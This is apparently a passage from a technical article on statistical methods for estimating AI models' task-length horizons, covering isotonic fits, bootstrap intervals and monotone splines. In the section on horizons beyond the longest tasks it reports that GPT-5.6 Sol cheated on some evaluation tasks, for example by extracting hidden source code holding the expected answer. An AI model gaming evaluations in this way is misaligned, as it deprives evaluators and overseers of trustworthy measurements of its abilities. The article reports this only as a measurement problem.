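If s(x) already falls throughout, the horizon is the point where it crosses 50%. If it dips below 50% and later rises above it, the later stretch above 50% adds to the horizon. The calculation is equivalent to sorting the curve's values from highest to lowest. *Improving Point and Interval Estimates of Monotone Functions by Rearrangement* (2008) covers this operation, known as rearrangement. Dette, Neumeyer and Pilz also replace the sharp cut-off at q with a gradual one, which makes the final curve smooth.

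The evaluator has to choose how widely to smooth, which isotonic regression doesn't require. A wide average hides real drops, such as the one Kwa and colleagues noted between tasks under a minute and longer ones. A narrow average leaves most of the random variation in the curve, so chance successes on a group of long tasks add directly to the horizon.

The table compares the methods on the eight-length example. The sorted curve uses straight lines through the observed rates, with no smoothing, to keep the arithmetic simple. The logistic fit uses equal weights and no regularisation. The last two columns show the effect of the small change at 240 minutes.

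| Method | 80% horizon (minutes) | 50% horizon (minutes) | 50% horizon if the 240-minute rate is 0.59 | 50% horizon if it is 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest length at or above the level | 4 | 60 | 60 | 240 |
| Isotonic fit, interpolated | 7.4 | 98 | 118 | 242 |
| Centred isotonic regression | 10.1 | 103 | 162 | 172 |
| Sorted curve, no smoothing | 6.2 | 98 | 155 | 164 |
| Logistic fit | 13.2 | 88 | 105 | 108 |

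Centred isotonic regression and the sorted curve both avoid the large jump. When the rate is 0.59, they also give a horizon well above 120 minutes, although the isotonic fit is already slightly below 50% at 120 minutes. The good result at 240 minutes makes both curves fall gradually over that range. The logistic fit is the most stable of the five because all eight results determine its two parameters, but that doesn't show that 105 minutes is closer to the truth than 162.

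### The median over bootstrap fits

Bootstrapping can reduce the jumps without the evaluator having to choose a smoothing width. The evaluator draws many new datasets from the original one, with replacement, and fits an isotonic curve to each. The steps fall in different places in different fits, so the median crossing usually changes more gradually than the crossing of a single fit. Gulyas (2026) uses a version of this method in *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, reading each horizon from the median curve.

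The median of the crossings is the length at which the median curve crosses 50%, apart from ties. A falling curve crosses 50% beyond a given length exactly when its value at that length is above 50%. So more than half of the crossings lie beyond that length exactly when the median curve is above 50% there.

This remedy assumes that the resampled datasets vary roughly as new task suites would. If the evaluator resamples runs but keeps the same tasks, the fits will vary too little, because repeated runs of one task tend to have the same outcome. The median can still move sharply if the crossings form two clusters of about equal size, one on each side of a long block.

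### What dose-finding simulations found

Oron and Flournoy compared ordinary interpolation with centred isotonic regression on simulated trials with five evenly spaced doses and 20, 40 or 80 subjects, split equally between the doses. They drew 5,000 random response curves from each of three families. The logistic and Weibull families are common in dose-response work. The third family has a staircase shape, with level stretches separated by steep rises, and they included it as a hard case for their own method, centred isotonic regression.

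The two methods gave different dose estimates in about 30% to 45% of trials with logistic curves and 18% to 33% with Weibull curves. When they differed, the mean squared error of centred isotonic regression was about 40% lower for logistic curves and nearly 50% lower for Weibull curves. These figures are averages over the doses for 25% and 50% response.

For staircase curves, the method's advantage disappeared in larger trials. Its error was 24% lower with 20 subjects but 6% higher with 80. The method slopes the curve across stretches that are actually level, and more data doesn't correct this.

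A separate set of simulations measured bias in the response rates estimated by centred and ordinary isotonic regression. For logistic and Weibull curves, neither method's bias exceeded about 0.034, which was far smaller than the typical random error. For staircase curves, centred isotonic regression put the response rate about 0.14 too low at the second dose and 0.11 to 0.12 too high at the fourth, while ordinary isotonic regression had a bias of no more than about 0.01 at those doses. The centred method's bias at the second dose was almost the same with 80 subjects as with 20.

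The staircase results may matter for AI models, because the spline that Nguyen and Fithian fitted is flat between 2 and 30 minutes and success drops after METR's shortest tasks. If those features are real, centred isotonic regression could estimate too high a success rate at the start of the flat range and too low a rate at its end. Horizons near either end would be affected most.

Oron and Flournoy also tested two ways to put a 90% confidence interval around the estimated dose. Both start from confidence limits for the response rate. The "local" method divides the width of the response rate's interval by the slope of the fitted curve, because the same error in the rate produces a larger error in the dose where the curve is shallow. The "global" method takes the doses at which the upper and lower limits cross the target rate.

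| Curve family | Subjects | Local intervals: share containing the true dose | Global intervals: share containing the true dose | Trials with a finite global interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 20 | 93% | 98% | 45% |
| Logistic | 80 | 95% | 97% | 86% |
| Weibull | 20 | 92% | 97% | 55% |
| Weibull | 80 | 93% | 96% | 92% |
| Staircase | 20 | 84% | 93% | 64% |
| Staircase | 80 | 74% | 69% | 97% |

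For smooth curves, both methods covered the true dose at least as often as intended. The global method often failed to give a finite interval, because one of the limits never reached the target rate. Oron and Flournoy recommend the local method, which found an interval in at least 95% of trials. For staircase curves, both methods' coverage fell well below 90% as the number of subjects grew.

Many real trials choose each dose according to the previous responses. In simulations of one such design, local intervals covered the true dose only 80% of the time with 20 subjects, even for logistic and Weibull curves. With 80 subjects, coverage was 91% to 92%. An evaluator who chose tasks close to an AI model's apparent horizon to reduce the number of runs might have a similar problem.

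These coverage figures don't apply directly to METR's data, because they come from simulations in which subjects respond independently. An AI model's runs on the same task are correlated, so six runs on one task provide much less information than six subjects.

### Horizons beyond the longest tasks

All these methods need the curve to reach the chosen level somewhere in the suite. If an AI model's fitted success rate is still above 50% at the longest tasks, a monotone fit shows only that the 50% horizon is longer than those tasks. The 80% horizon may still be measurable. If a weak AI model fails most of the shortest tasks, the fit gives only an upper limit on its horizon.

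An isotonic fit can also cross 50% near the longest task length because of a single task, which is weak evidence for a horizon. The fitted rate at the longest length can't be higher than the observed rate there. If that length has only one task and the AI model fails most of its runs on it, the fit will end below 50% even if the AI model succeeded at everything else.

Grouping the longest tasks into one band before fitting reduces this risk, but a small band is still unreliable. Suppose the band contains five independent tasks, and the AI model has a 60% chance of being able to do each one. It would be able to do two or fewer about 32% of the time, which would put the band's success rate below 50%.

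A logistic fit still gives a horizon estimate beyond the longest tasks, because its assumed shape continues past them. In a March research note, METR (2026) points out that the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the data hardly constrain the far end of the curve. Results on easy tasks can then change the estimate considerably. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The change made the fitted curve steeper, so it reached 50% at a shorter task length.

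More flexible curves can fail to give a horizon. In the same note, METR added random errors to the task lengths to estimate how much the existing errors affect horizons. For Opus 4.6, local linear fits, which fit a straight line to the tasks around each length, sometimes did not cross 50%. METR therefore gave no corrected 50% horizon for that method, though it gave an 80% horizon of 1 hour 23 minutes.

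The median horizon over bootstrap fits can still be computed when some fits never cross 50%. The evaluator can count each fit that stays above 50% as having a horizon beyond the longest task, and the median will still lie within the suite's range of task lengths if these are fewer than half of the fits. Discarding those fits would bias the horizon downwards, because only the shorter estimates would remain.

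METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page of running estimates on 8 May 2026, the day it posted its warning about measurements above 16 hours. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Mythos Preview was the first AI model in that range. Only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, and METR doesn't give precise estimates above that length. A horizon of "at least 16 hours" has the same form as the lower limit from a monotone fit, although METR's estimate comes from a logistic curve.

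METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much an extrapolated horizon can vary. The AI model cheated on some tasks, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
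| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. A monotone fit couldn't have produced the second or third estimate, because both are longer than any task in the suite.

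Finding a crossing at those lengths without assuming the curve's shape requires longer tasks. Adding even a moderate number of long tasks helps a logistic fit. METR (2026) reported with the release of Time Horizon 1.1 that the upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times after the number of tasks of eight hours or more roughly doubled. The much longer tasks in METR's November 2026 update should also extend the range over which a monotone fit can find a crossing, if their estimated human times are reasonably accurate.

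## How precise is a horizon from a monotone fit?

A horizon from an isotonic fit is much less precise than one from a logistic fit, if the logistic curve has the right shape. In a simplified calculation for a suite the size of METR's, the 95% interval for the 50% horizon extends a factor of about 3 in each direction, compared with about 1.7 for the logistic fit.

The logistic fit gains precision from tasks far from the horizon because they help determine its two parameters. An isotonic fit has to rely on tasks of similar length to estimate the success rate near the horizon.

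Suppose an evaluator averages results over a window h doublings wide. If the suite has n tasks and a share g of them in each doubling, the window contains about gnh tasks. The random error of the average is about √(p(1 − p)/(gnh)), which shrinks as the window widens. But the true success rate also changes across the window, by about |p′|h, where p′ is the slope of the success curve per doubling. The two errors are equal when

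h³ = p(1 − p) / (p′² g n)

Using eight times as many tasks halves both the best window width and the error, so the error shrinks as n^(−1/3). The error of a logistic fit shrinks as n^(−1/2), so halving it takes only four times as many tasks. In an isotonic fit, the length of PAVA's blocks sets the window width.

### Chernoff's distribution

Groeneboom and Wellner (2001), in *Computing Chernoff's Distribution*, give the large-sample result for pass/fail data. One of their applications uses people's ages and whether each person is immune to rubella, where the share who have become immune can only rise with age. An AI model's failure rate should rise with task length in the same way. In the notation used here, the result is

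fitted rate − true rate ≈ (4p(1 − p)|p′| / (g n))^(1/3) × Z

Z follows Chernoff's distribution, which takes the place of the normal distribution. It is symmetric around zero and has thinner tails than the normal, and 95% of its values lie between −0.998 and 0.998.

Dividing by the slope turns an error in the success rate into an error in the log of the horizon:

error in x ≈ (4p(1 − p) / (p′² g n))^(1/3) × Z

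The division is only a shortcut, because an isotonic fit is made of steps and has no useful slope. Tang, Banerjee and Michailidis (2011), in *A two-stage hybrid procedure for estimating an inverse regression function*, state the result directly for the point where the steps cross the chosen level. They assume the random error has the same variance at every length, which is nearly true for pass/fail data around a 50% crossing. Banerjee (2007), in *Likelihood based inference for monotone response models*, extends the cube-root theory to a wider family of monotone problems.

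The formula comes from a running score that adds up each observed success rate minus 0.5, starting from the shortest tasks. This score peaks at the longest length where the isotonic fit is at least 50%. In the eight-length example, the score is 1.20 at 30 minutes, 1.45 at 60 and 1.35 at 120, so it peaks at 60 minutes.

A task u doublings beyond the true horizon changes the score by −|p′|u on average, so the expected score falls from its peak along the parabola −½gn|p′|u². Randomness in the results adds a random walk with variance gnp(1 − p)|u|. Chernoff's distribution describes where standard Brownian motion, a random walk in continuous time, peaks after subtracting the parabola t². Rescaling u so that the random walk and the parabola have equal coefficients gives the formula above, including the 4.

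### The interval for 228 tasks

Suppose a suite has 228 tasks spread evenly over 16 doublings, which is roughly the range from one second to 18 hours. This gives 14.25 tasks per doubling. The true curve falls by 0.125 per doubling where it crosses 50%, and the AI model either always or never solves each task. Then

4 × 0.5 × 0.5 / (0.125² × 14.25) = 4.49

The cube root is 1.65, and multiplying it by 0.998 still gives 1.65 to two decimal places. The 95% interval is therefore ±1.65 doublings, or a factor of 2^1.65 ≈ 3.1 in each direction.

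A logistic curve has a slope of b/4 at its midpoint, so the matching curve has b = 0.5. If the tasks extended indefinitely in both directions, the standard error of m would be 1/√(bgn) = 0.375, which gives an interval of ±0.73 doublings. With the horizon in the middle of a 16-doubling range, a little information is missing at the ends and the interval is ±0.75 doublings, but the factor is about 1.7 in either case.

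| | Isotonic fit | Correct logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, 228 tasks | ±1.65 doublings (factor of 3.1) | ±0.75 doublings (factor of 1.7) |
| 80% horizon, 228 tasks | ±1.9 doublings (factor of 3.8) | ±1.0 doublings (factor of 2.0) |
| 50% horizon, 1,824 tasks | ±0.82 doublings (factor of 1.8) | ±0.26 doublings (factor of 1.2) |

An isotonic fit would need about 2,400 tasks to match the precision the logistic fit gets from 228. This comparison favours the logistic fit because it assumes the true curve is logistic. If it isn't, the logistic fit's interval may be centred on the wrong length, and adding tasks will only narrow it around that length.

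These figures depend heavily on the slope. Kwa and colleagues' ratios between 50% and 80% horizons imply values of b up to about 0.69, which gives a slope of 0.17 at the midpoint. At that slope, the isotonic interval would narrow to ±1.33 doublings, or a factor of 2.5 in either direction.

The calculation also assumes that tasks are independent and equally weighted, that their lengths are exact, and that many tasks lie on both sides of the crossing. METR's data violate all of these assumptions. METR estimates that 80% of individual human completion times are within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. Time Horizon 1.1 has 26 tasks between 8 and 16 hours but only five longer than that, so the formula doesn't apply to a horizon near the end of the suite.

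An evaluator who can choose task lengths can estimate the horizon more precisely. Tang and colleagues propose using some of the observations for an isotonic fit, then placing the rest at two task lengths, one on each side of the estimated crossing. A straight line through the results at those two lengths gives the final estimate, whose error shrinks as n^(−1/2). With 114 tasks in each stage and the slope used above, the large-sample interval would be ±0.73 doublings, about the same as for the logistic fit but without assuming a logistic shape.

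This would be hard with METR's kind of task, because evaluators know a task's length only after humans have completed it, and the next AI model would need new tasks around a different horizon. But the method does suggest where additional tasks would be most useful for measuring one AI model well.

### What the falling constraint guarantees

If the true success rate falls with task length, requiring the fitted curve to fall can't make the fit worse overall. *Contraction and uniform convergence of isotonic regression* (Yang and Barber, 2017) proves that isotonic regression never moves two sets of data further apart. Applied to the observed and true success rates, it leaves the true rates unchanged because they already fall, so the fitted rates are at least as close to the true rates as the observed rates were. With equal weights, this holds for the average absolute error, the average squared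 error and the largest error.

For example, suppose the true rates at 15, 30 and 60 minutes are 0.75, 0.68 and 0.60, and the observed rates are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.75, as in the eight-length example. PAVA pools the three lengths at 0.683, which reduces the largest error from 0.15 to 0.083. The guarantee applies to the curve as a whole, so the error at a single length can still grow, and the estimated horizon can move further from the true one.

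The fit is also more accurate where the true curve is flat. *On risk bounds in isotonic and other shape restricted regression problems* (Chatterjee, Guntuboyina and Sen, 2015) shows that the average squared error shrinks as n^(−2/3) when the true curve changes steadily, but as (log n)/n, almost as fast as 1/n, when it is level. This is because PAVA can form long blocks where the curve is level and average many tasks in each. If the true curve consists of a few level stretches, the isotonic fit is nearly as accurate as one made by an evaluator who knew in advance where each stretch began and ended.

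In a small suite, "nearly" allows a large gap between the monotone fit and the informed evaluator. According to Guntuboyina and Sen, the fit's squared error is at most 4 log(en/k) times the informed evaluator's, where n is the number of tasks and k is the number of level stretches. For 228 tasks and two stretches, the limit is about 23 times. The actual error may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

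Where the curve is flat, the success rate is easier to estimate precisely, but the horizon is harder, because a small error in the rate moves the point where the curve crosses 50% a long way. If the slope at the crossing were a quarter of the one assumed above, the interval would be 2.5 times as wide, at ±4.2 doublings. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat range from 2 to 30 minutes, which is only 3.9 doublings long. If an AI model had a 50% success rate there, its horizon could be almost anywhere in that range.

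The contrast is greater if the curve is flat only at the crossing point, as a cubic can be. *Bootstrap-Assisted Inference for Generalized Grenander-type Estimators* (Cattaneo, Jansson and Nagasawa, 2023) has results implying that the error in the success rate then shrinks as n^(−3/7), which is faster than usual. The error in the horizon shrinks only as n^(−1/7), so halving it would take 128 times as many tasks.

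Yang and Barber also give a confidence band for the whole curve, which needs no estimate of the slope. It averages the fitted rates over every possible window of tasks and adds a margin. For pass/fail data and a suite of 228 tasks, their constants give a 95% margin of about 5.3/√k for a window of k tasks, so even an average over half the suite has a margin of ±0.49. A sharper constant would halve the margin, but the band would still be too wide to give a useful horizon.

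### Why more runs add little

Nguyen and Fithian measured the dependence between runs by counting how often all of an AI model's runs on a task had the same outcome. This happened for 83% of model-task pairs in METR's data, compared with about 60% expected if runs succeeded independently at the rates given by a fitted logistic curve.

The 60% figure is high because it includes many tasks that are far too easy or far too hard for the AI model. The difference from independent runs is much larger near the horizon. Six independent runs, each with a 50% chance of success, would all agree only 3% of the time, but GPT-5's runs all agreed on about two thirds of the tasks near its horizon.

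GPT-5's pattern can be used to estimate roughly how much extra runs help. Suppose that near the crossing an AI model always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the rest on any given run. The table gives the isotonic interval for the 228-task suite.

| Runs per task | If all runs were independent | With the GPT-5 pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1.65 doublings (factor of 3.1) | ±1.65 doublings (factor of 3.1) |
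| 6 | ±0.91 doublings (factor of 1.9) | ±1.48 doublings (factor of 2.8) |
| Unlimited | No error | ±1.44 doublings (factor of 2.7) |

Increasing the number of runs from one to six makes the horizon estimate slightly more precise, and further runs add almost nothing. The remaining uncertainty comes from which tasks happen to be in the suite.

Tasks in the same family also tend to have similar outcomes, so even 228 overstates the amount of independent evidence. The suite has 79 families. In the extreme case where all tasks in a family had the same length and outcome, the real sample size would be 79. If the families were also spread evenly, the isotonic interval would be ±2.3 doublings (a factor of 5) and the logistic interval ±1.3 doublings (a factor of 2.4).

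METR reports that its published intervals often extend a factor of 2 in each direction, which lies between the logistic figures for 228 independent tasks and for 79. The intervals are wider for AI models whose horizons are close to the length of the suite's longest tasks. For example, in January METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

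### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

The ordinary bootstrap repeatedly resamples as many tasks as the suite contains and re-estimates the horizon each time. To get an interval, the evaluator uses the spread of these refitted horizons around the original estimate to approximate the spread of the estimate around the true horizon.

For an isotonic fit this substitution doesn't work, even with an unlimited number of tasks. Michael Kosorok proved in 2008 that the bootstrap fails for a close relative of isotonic regression, the Grenander estimator, which fits a falling curve to the density of a set of measurements. Sen, Banerjee and Woodroofe (2010) found in *Inconsistency of bootstrap* that the bootstrap distribution doesn't even settle to a fixed shape as the data grow, though one step of their argument relies on simulation.

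The running score helps explain the failure. Around the true horizon, the expected score is a smooth parabola, whose curvature limits how far random variation can move the peak. A resampled score varies around the observed score, which already has random ups and downs. Over the distances that matter for the horizon, these ups and downs are as large as those that resampling adds, so the resampled peaks tend to cluster at chance high points in the observed score. A larger suite doesn't help, because the relevant distances shrink along with the random variation.

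Sen and colleagues showed that drawing new results from the fitted curve instead of the raw data also fails, and said they found this the more surprising of the two failures. The fitted curve is a staircase, so it lacks the slope that the true curve has at the crossing.

The median over bootstrap fits can still be a reasonable way to smooth the estimate, but the interval between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of those fits isn't guaranteed to contain the true value 95% of the time.

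### Four ways to get a valid interval

The m-out-of-n bootstrap draws m tasks from a suite of n, where m is smaller than n. With fewer tasks, the peak of the running score varies over a wider range, and over that range the observed score looks more like a smooth parabola. Sen and colleagues proved that this method works for the Grenander estimator if m grows with n but more slowly.

Horizons from the smaller samples vary too much, so the evaluator has to multiply their deviations from the original estimate by (m/n)^(1/3), where m is the number of tasks in each smaller sample and n is the number in the full suite. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* uses m = n^(2/3). For a suite of 228 tasks, this gives samples of 37 and a multiplier of 0.55. Without this step, the interval would be 1.8 times too wide. With only 37 tasks spread over 16 doublings, the large-sample theory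 may also be inaccurate.

A smoothed bootstrap draws new results from a smooth falling curve instead of from the data. For a success curve, the evaluator can keep the task lengths, use the smooth curve's probabilities to generate a success or failure for each task, and refit. The curve that generates the simulated results has a true slope at the crossing. Sen and colleagues proved that the version for densities is valid if both the smooth curve and its slope approach the truth as the data grow. The evaluator must choose how much to smooth, and too much smoothing makes the slope too shallow and the interval too wide.

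The likelihood-ratio method avoids both resampling and smoothing. Banerjee and Wellner (2001), in *Likelihood ratio tests for monotone functions*, test whether a monotone curve has a given value at a given point. For a horizon, the evaluator picks a candidate length and fits the curve twice, once freely and once forced to pass through 50% at that length. The test statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood between the two fits. The confidence interval contains every candidate length for which this statistic is small enough.

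The evaluator can compute the forced fit by running PAVA separately on the tasks shorter than the candidate horizon and on the longer ones, then raising any rate below 50% on the short side to 50% and lowering any rate above 50% on the long side to 50%. For large samples, the likelihood-ratio statistic has the same distribution whatever the slope of the curve or the spacing of the tasks. Its 95% cut-off is about 2.3, compared with 3.84 for the chi-squared distribution used in most likelihood-ratio tests.

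The table applies the method to the eight-length example, with 20 tasks at each length that the AI model either always or never solves.

| Candidate for the 50% horizon | What forcing the curve through 50% changes | Test statistic | In the 95% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 15 and 30 minutes | Lowers the rates at 30 and 60 minutes to 0.50 | 7.5 | No |
| Between 30 and 60 minutes | Lowers the rate at 60 minutes to 0.50 | 4.6 | No |
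| Between 60 and 120 minutes | Nothing | 0 | Yes |
| Between 120 and 240 minutes | Raises the rate at 120 minutes to 0.50 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Between 240 and 480 minutes | Raises the rates at 120 and 240 minutes to 0.50 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Over 480 minutes | Raises the rates at 120, 240 and 480 minutes to 0.50 | 15.6 | No |

The interval runs from 60 to 480 minutes and extends much further above the estimate than below it. This asymmetry is reasonable because the AI model did slightly better at 240 minutes (45%) than at 120 (40%), and neither rate is far below 50%. The Chernoff formula gives a symmetric interval, so it would not show this. The cut-off assumes that task lengths are spread out continuously, so with only eight lengths the interval is not exact and the example only illustrates the procedure.

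Banerjee and Wellner (2005), in *Confidence Intervals for Current Status Data*, compared interval methods on simulated data and on the rubella data, and found likelihood-ratio intervals preferable in several respects. The main alternative is to put estimates into the Chernoff formula, which requires estimating the slope. Tang and colleagues warn that this method performs poorly in small samples for that reason. If the estimated slope is half the true one, the interval is 1.6 times as wide as it should be.

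Cattaneo and colleagues show that the ordinary bootstrap reproduces the random part of the running totals correctly and goes wrong only in the average part, which should be a parabola. Their method repairs this by subtracting the observed totals from the resampled ones, which leaves the random part, and adding back a parabola. The evaluator has to estimate only one number, the parabola's curvature, and the paper gives an automatic way to do it. The method can also adapt when the curve's flatness at the crossing is unknown. It gives an interval for the success rate at a chosen length, and an evaluator can turn this into an interval for the horizon by keeping every length whose interval includes 50%.

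### METR's bootstrap and an isotonic fit

METR's three-level bootstrap draws task families with replacement, then tasks within each chosen family, then runs within each chosen task. For each sample, it recalculates the family weights and refits the logistic curve separately for each AI model. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons forms the confidence interval.

With an isotonic fit, this procedure would still sample each family of similar tasks as a group, and it wouldn't count repeated runs as new tasks. The resulting intervals would reflect how much the horizon depends on a few families near the crossing.

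The procedure wouldn't reliably give the isotonic interval 95% coverage, because drawing families with replacement doesn't solve the problem that Sen and colleagues identified. Its three levels also introduce an error in the other direction. Differences between families already reflect chance variation in their tasks and runs, so drawing tasks and runs again counts some of that variation twice and tends to widen the intervals. The sizes of both errors are unknown for METR's data, so they may not cancel out.

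The remedies must also be adapted, because their standard versions assume independent observations. An m-out-of-n bootstrap should draw whole families of tasks, but with 79 families, each resample of size 79^(2/3) would contain only about 18, which is very few for locating a crossing. The likelihood-ratio cut-off is too low if similar tasks are treated as independent. A smoothed bootstrap may be the easiest to adapt, since the evaluator can simulate families whose tasks tend to succeed or fail together. This requires an estimate of how strongly outcomes within a family are correlated, which can come from Nguyen and Fithian's statistical models.

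Comparisons between AI models are somewhat more precise than the models' separate intervals suggest. The models attempt the same tasks, so an unusually easy set of long tasks raises all their horizons together. METR notes that this makes the error bars for relative comparisons a bit smaller, but still advises against reading much into a 10% or 20% lead. To compute an interval for the ratio of two horizons, an evaluator should use the same resampled or simulated tasks for both models, so that the shared part of the error cancels.

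## What lies between a free monotone curve and a logistic one?

Monotone splines lie between the two. An evaluator can make one stiff enough to be almost logistic, or flexible enough to follow the data nearly as closely as an isotonic fit. The main reason to use one is precision. An isotonic fit needs about ten times as many tasks as a correct logistic fit to locate a 50% horizon equally well, and a spline narrows that gap by assuming that success changes smoothly with task length. Fitting one shape to many AI models at once can narrow it further.

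### Building a curve that can only fall

A spline's polynomial pieces meet at chosen task lengths called knots. Ramsay (1988), in *Monotone Regression Splines in Action*, showed how to use splines that only rise or only fall. His applications included dose-response curves and the analysis of test questions, both of which resemble estimating a success curve.

The building blocks are I-splines, and each one comes from a bump called an M-spline. The bump is never negative, is zero outside a short stretch of the axis, and has an area of one. Adding up that area from left to right gives the I-spline, which stays at 0 before the bump, rises across it, and stays at 1 afterwards. A sum of I-splines can't fall anywhere if none of the coefficients is negative:

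f(x) = b₁I₁(x) + b₂I₂(x) + … + bₙIₙ(x), with every bᵢ ≥ 0

For a success curve, f(x) represents the difficulty of tasks of log-length x. The fit subtracts it from a constant a, which represents the AI model's ability:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − f(x)

As f rises, the log-odds of success fall. Without this logit link, the spline could predict success rates above 100% or below zero.

The simplest bumps are rectangles, which turn the I-splines into straight ramps. Suppose task lengths run from 1 to 1,024 minutes, with interior knots at 2 and 32 minutes. The three ramps then cover one, four and five doublings. In the table, their coefficients are 0.6, 0.2 and 3, and a hypothetical AI model has a = 2.

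| Task length (minutes) | Ramp 1 | Ramp 2 | Ramp 3 | Difficulty f | Log-odds | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 88% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 80% |
| 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 79% |
| 32 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 128 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1,024 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.8 | −1.8 | 14% |

This curve is almost level from 2 to 32 minutes and steep on both sides, which a logistic curve can't be. The logistic curve is the special case where the coefficients, such as 0.6, 2.4 and 3, are proportional to the widths of their ramps, which makes f a straight line.

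Smooth curves need smoother bumps. A bump of order k is a blend of two neighbouring bumps of order k − 1:

Mᵢ(x | k) = k[(x − tᵢ)Mᵢ(x | k − 1) + (tᵢ₊ₖ − x)Mᵢ₊₁(x | k − 1)] / [(k − 1)(tᵢ₊ₖ − tᵢ)]

Here the t values are the knots, with each end of the range repeated k times. Order 1 gives rectangles and ramps, order 2 gives triangles and quadratic I-splines, and order 3 gives cubic I-splines. The number of coefficients is the number of interior knots plus the order. The software manual page *spline* (djmw, 2012) corrects errors in Ramsay's printed I-spline formulas, so anyone programming from his article should check the formulas against a later source.

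Quadratic I-splines with non-negative coefficients can form every rising curve that the knots permit. Meyer (2008), in *Inference Using Shape-Restricted Regression Splines*, points out that this isn't true of cubic ones. A cubic spline can rise throughout even if one of its coefficients is negative, so requiring non-negative coefficients excludes some valid curves, and the fit may miss the best one.

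### Knots and penalties

Each extra knot lets the curve bend in another place, but leaves fewer tasks to determine each bend. The monotone constraint reduces overfitting, because a run of lucky results on long tasks can flatten the curve but can't make it rise.

Meyer compared quadratic monotone splines with isotonic regression and with an ordinary penalised spline, which can fall as well as rise. She simulated 10,000 datasets for each setting, with normal errors of standard deviation 1. The true curve was either a straight line rising from 0 to 4 or an S-shape rising from about 0 to 5. The table gives the typical error of each fit.

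| True curve | Observations | Isotonic | Monotone spline, 2 knots | Monotone spline, 4 knots | Ordinary penalised spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 40 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Straight | 200 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| S-shaped | 40 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| S-shaped | 200 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The four-knot spline had a smaller error than isotonic regression in every setting, by 21% to 41%. Two knots were too few to fit the steep middle of the S-shape. This should matter less for AI success rates, because a logistic S-shape becomes a straight line on the log-odds scale, and the knots are then needed only to fit departures from that line.

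In theory, splines also fall between isotonic and logistic fits. If the true curve is smooth enough and the number of knots grows at the right rate, the error of a quadratic spline shrinks as n^(−3/7). Halving the error then takes about five times as many tasks, compared with eight times for an isotonic fit and four for a logistic one. Meyer's rule of thumb is to use two or three knots for up to about 500 observations, and more if the curve has steep sections.

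A penalty is an alternative to choosing the number of knots carefully. The evaluator uses plenty of knots and maximises

log-likelihood − λ × (a measure of how much the curve bends)

*On some extensions of shape-constrained generalized additive modelling in R* (Pya Arnqvist, 2024) describes software that does this for monotone curves and pass/fail data. It builds the curve from a sequence of coefficients, each of which must exceed the last. It writes each increase as an exponential, which is always positive, so the fitted curve can be nearly flat but never exactly flat. The software chooses λ by minimising an estimate of prediction error.

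With λ near zero, only the knots and the monotone constraint limit the curve. If the penalty is on curvature, a very large λ forces f to be a straight line, which is METR's logistic fit. Choosing λ from the data therefore means that the data determines how far the curve departs from the logistic shape. With METR's data, the software will tend to choose too small a λ, because repeated runs and similar tasks make chance patterns look well supported. It would be safer to judge each candidate λ by how well the resulting curve predicts whole task families left out of the fit.

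### One curve for each AI model, or one for all

METR fits each AI model separately. Pedersen, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical generalized additive models in ecology*, discuss the same choice for groups such as species of fish. Separate curves ignore what the groups have in common and can be very noisy if each group has little data. A single curve may not describe any one group well. Pedersen and colleagues often prefer a compromise in which each group has its own curve and a penalty pulls those curves towards a common one.

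Nguyen and Fithian used the same curve shape for all AI models and gave each model its own ability. Sharing the shape greatly reduces the number of parameters. A natural cubic spline, which is straight at both ends, has six parameters with four interior knots. The table lists the parameter counts for 26 AI models.

| Fit | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slope for each AI model | 52 |
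| Logistic, one shared slope | 27 |
| Separate spline for each AI model, four interior knots | 156 |
| One shared spline and slope, four interior knots | 31 |

Sharing also lets AI models of different strengths supply information about different parts of the curve. One run's information about the log-odds is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This product is 0.25 when p is 50% but less than 0.05 when p is 95%. A strong AI model nearly always succeeds on both 5-minute and 10-minute tasks, so its results provide little information about whether difficulty rises between those lengths. A weaker AI model with a success rate near 50% on those tasks provides much more. The 26 AI models vary so widely in strength that some have intermediate success rates at almost every length.

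But sharing doesn't add any tasks. If the suite's 20-minute tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI models, all 26 will do well on them, and the shared curve will bend to fit them. The extra AI models average out luck in individual runs and the peculiarities of each model, but not the luck in choosing the 228 tasks.

Sharing a curve shape requires the strong assumption that the gap between two AI models on the log-odds scale is the same at every task length, so their success curves can never cross. If an AI model is unusually reliable on short tasks for its 50% horizon, its estimated 80% horizon can't reflect that. But sharing mostly removes the odd result where better performance on long tasks shortens the 80% horizon. If the common shape stays fixed, extra successes raise an AI model's estimated ability and lengthen all its horizons.

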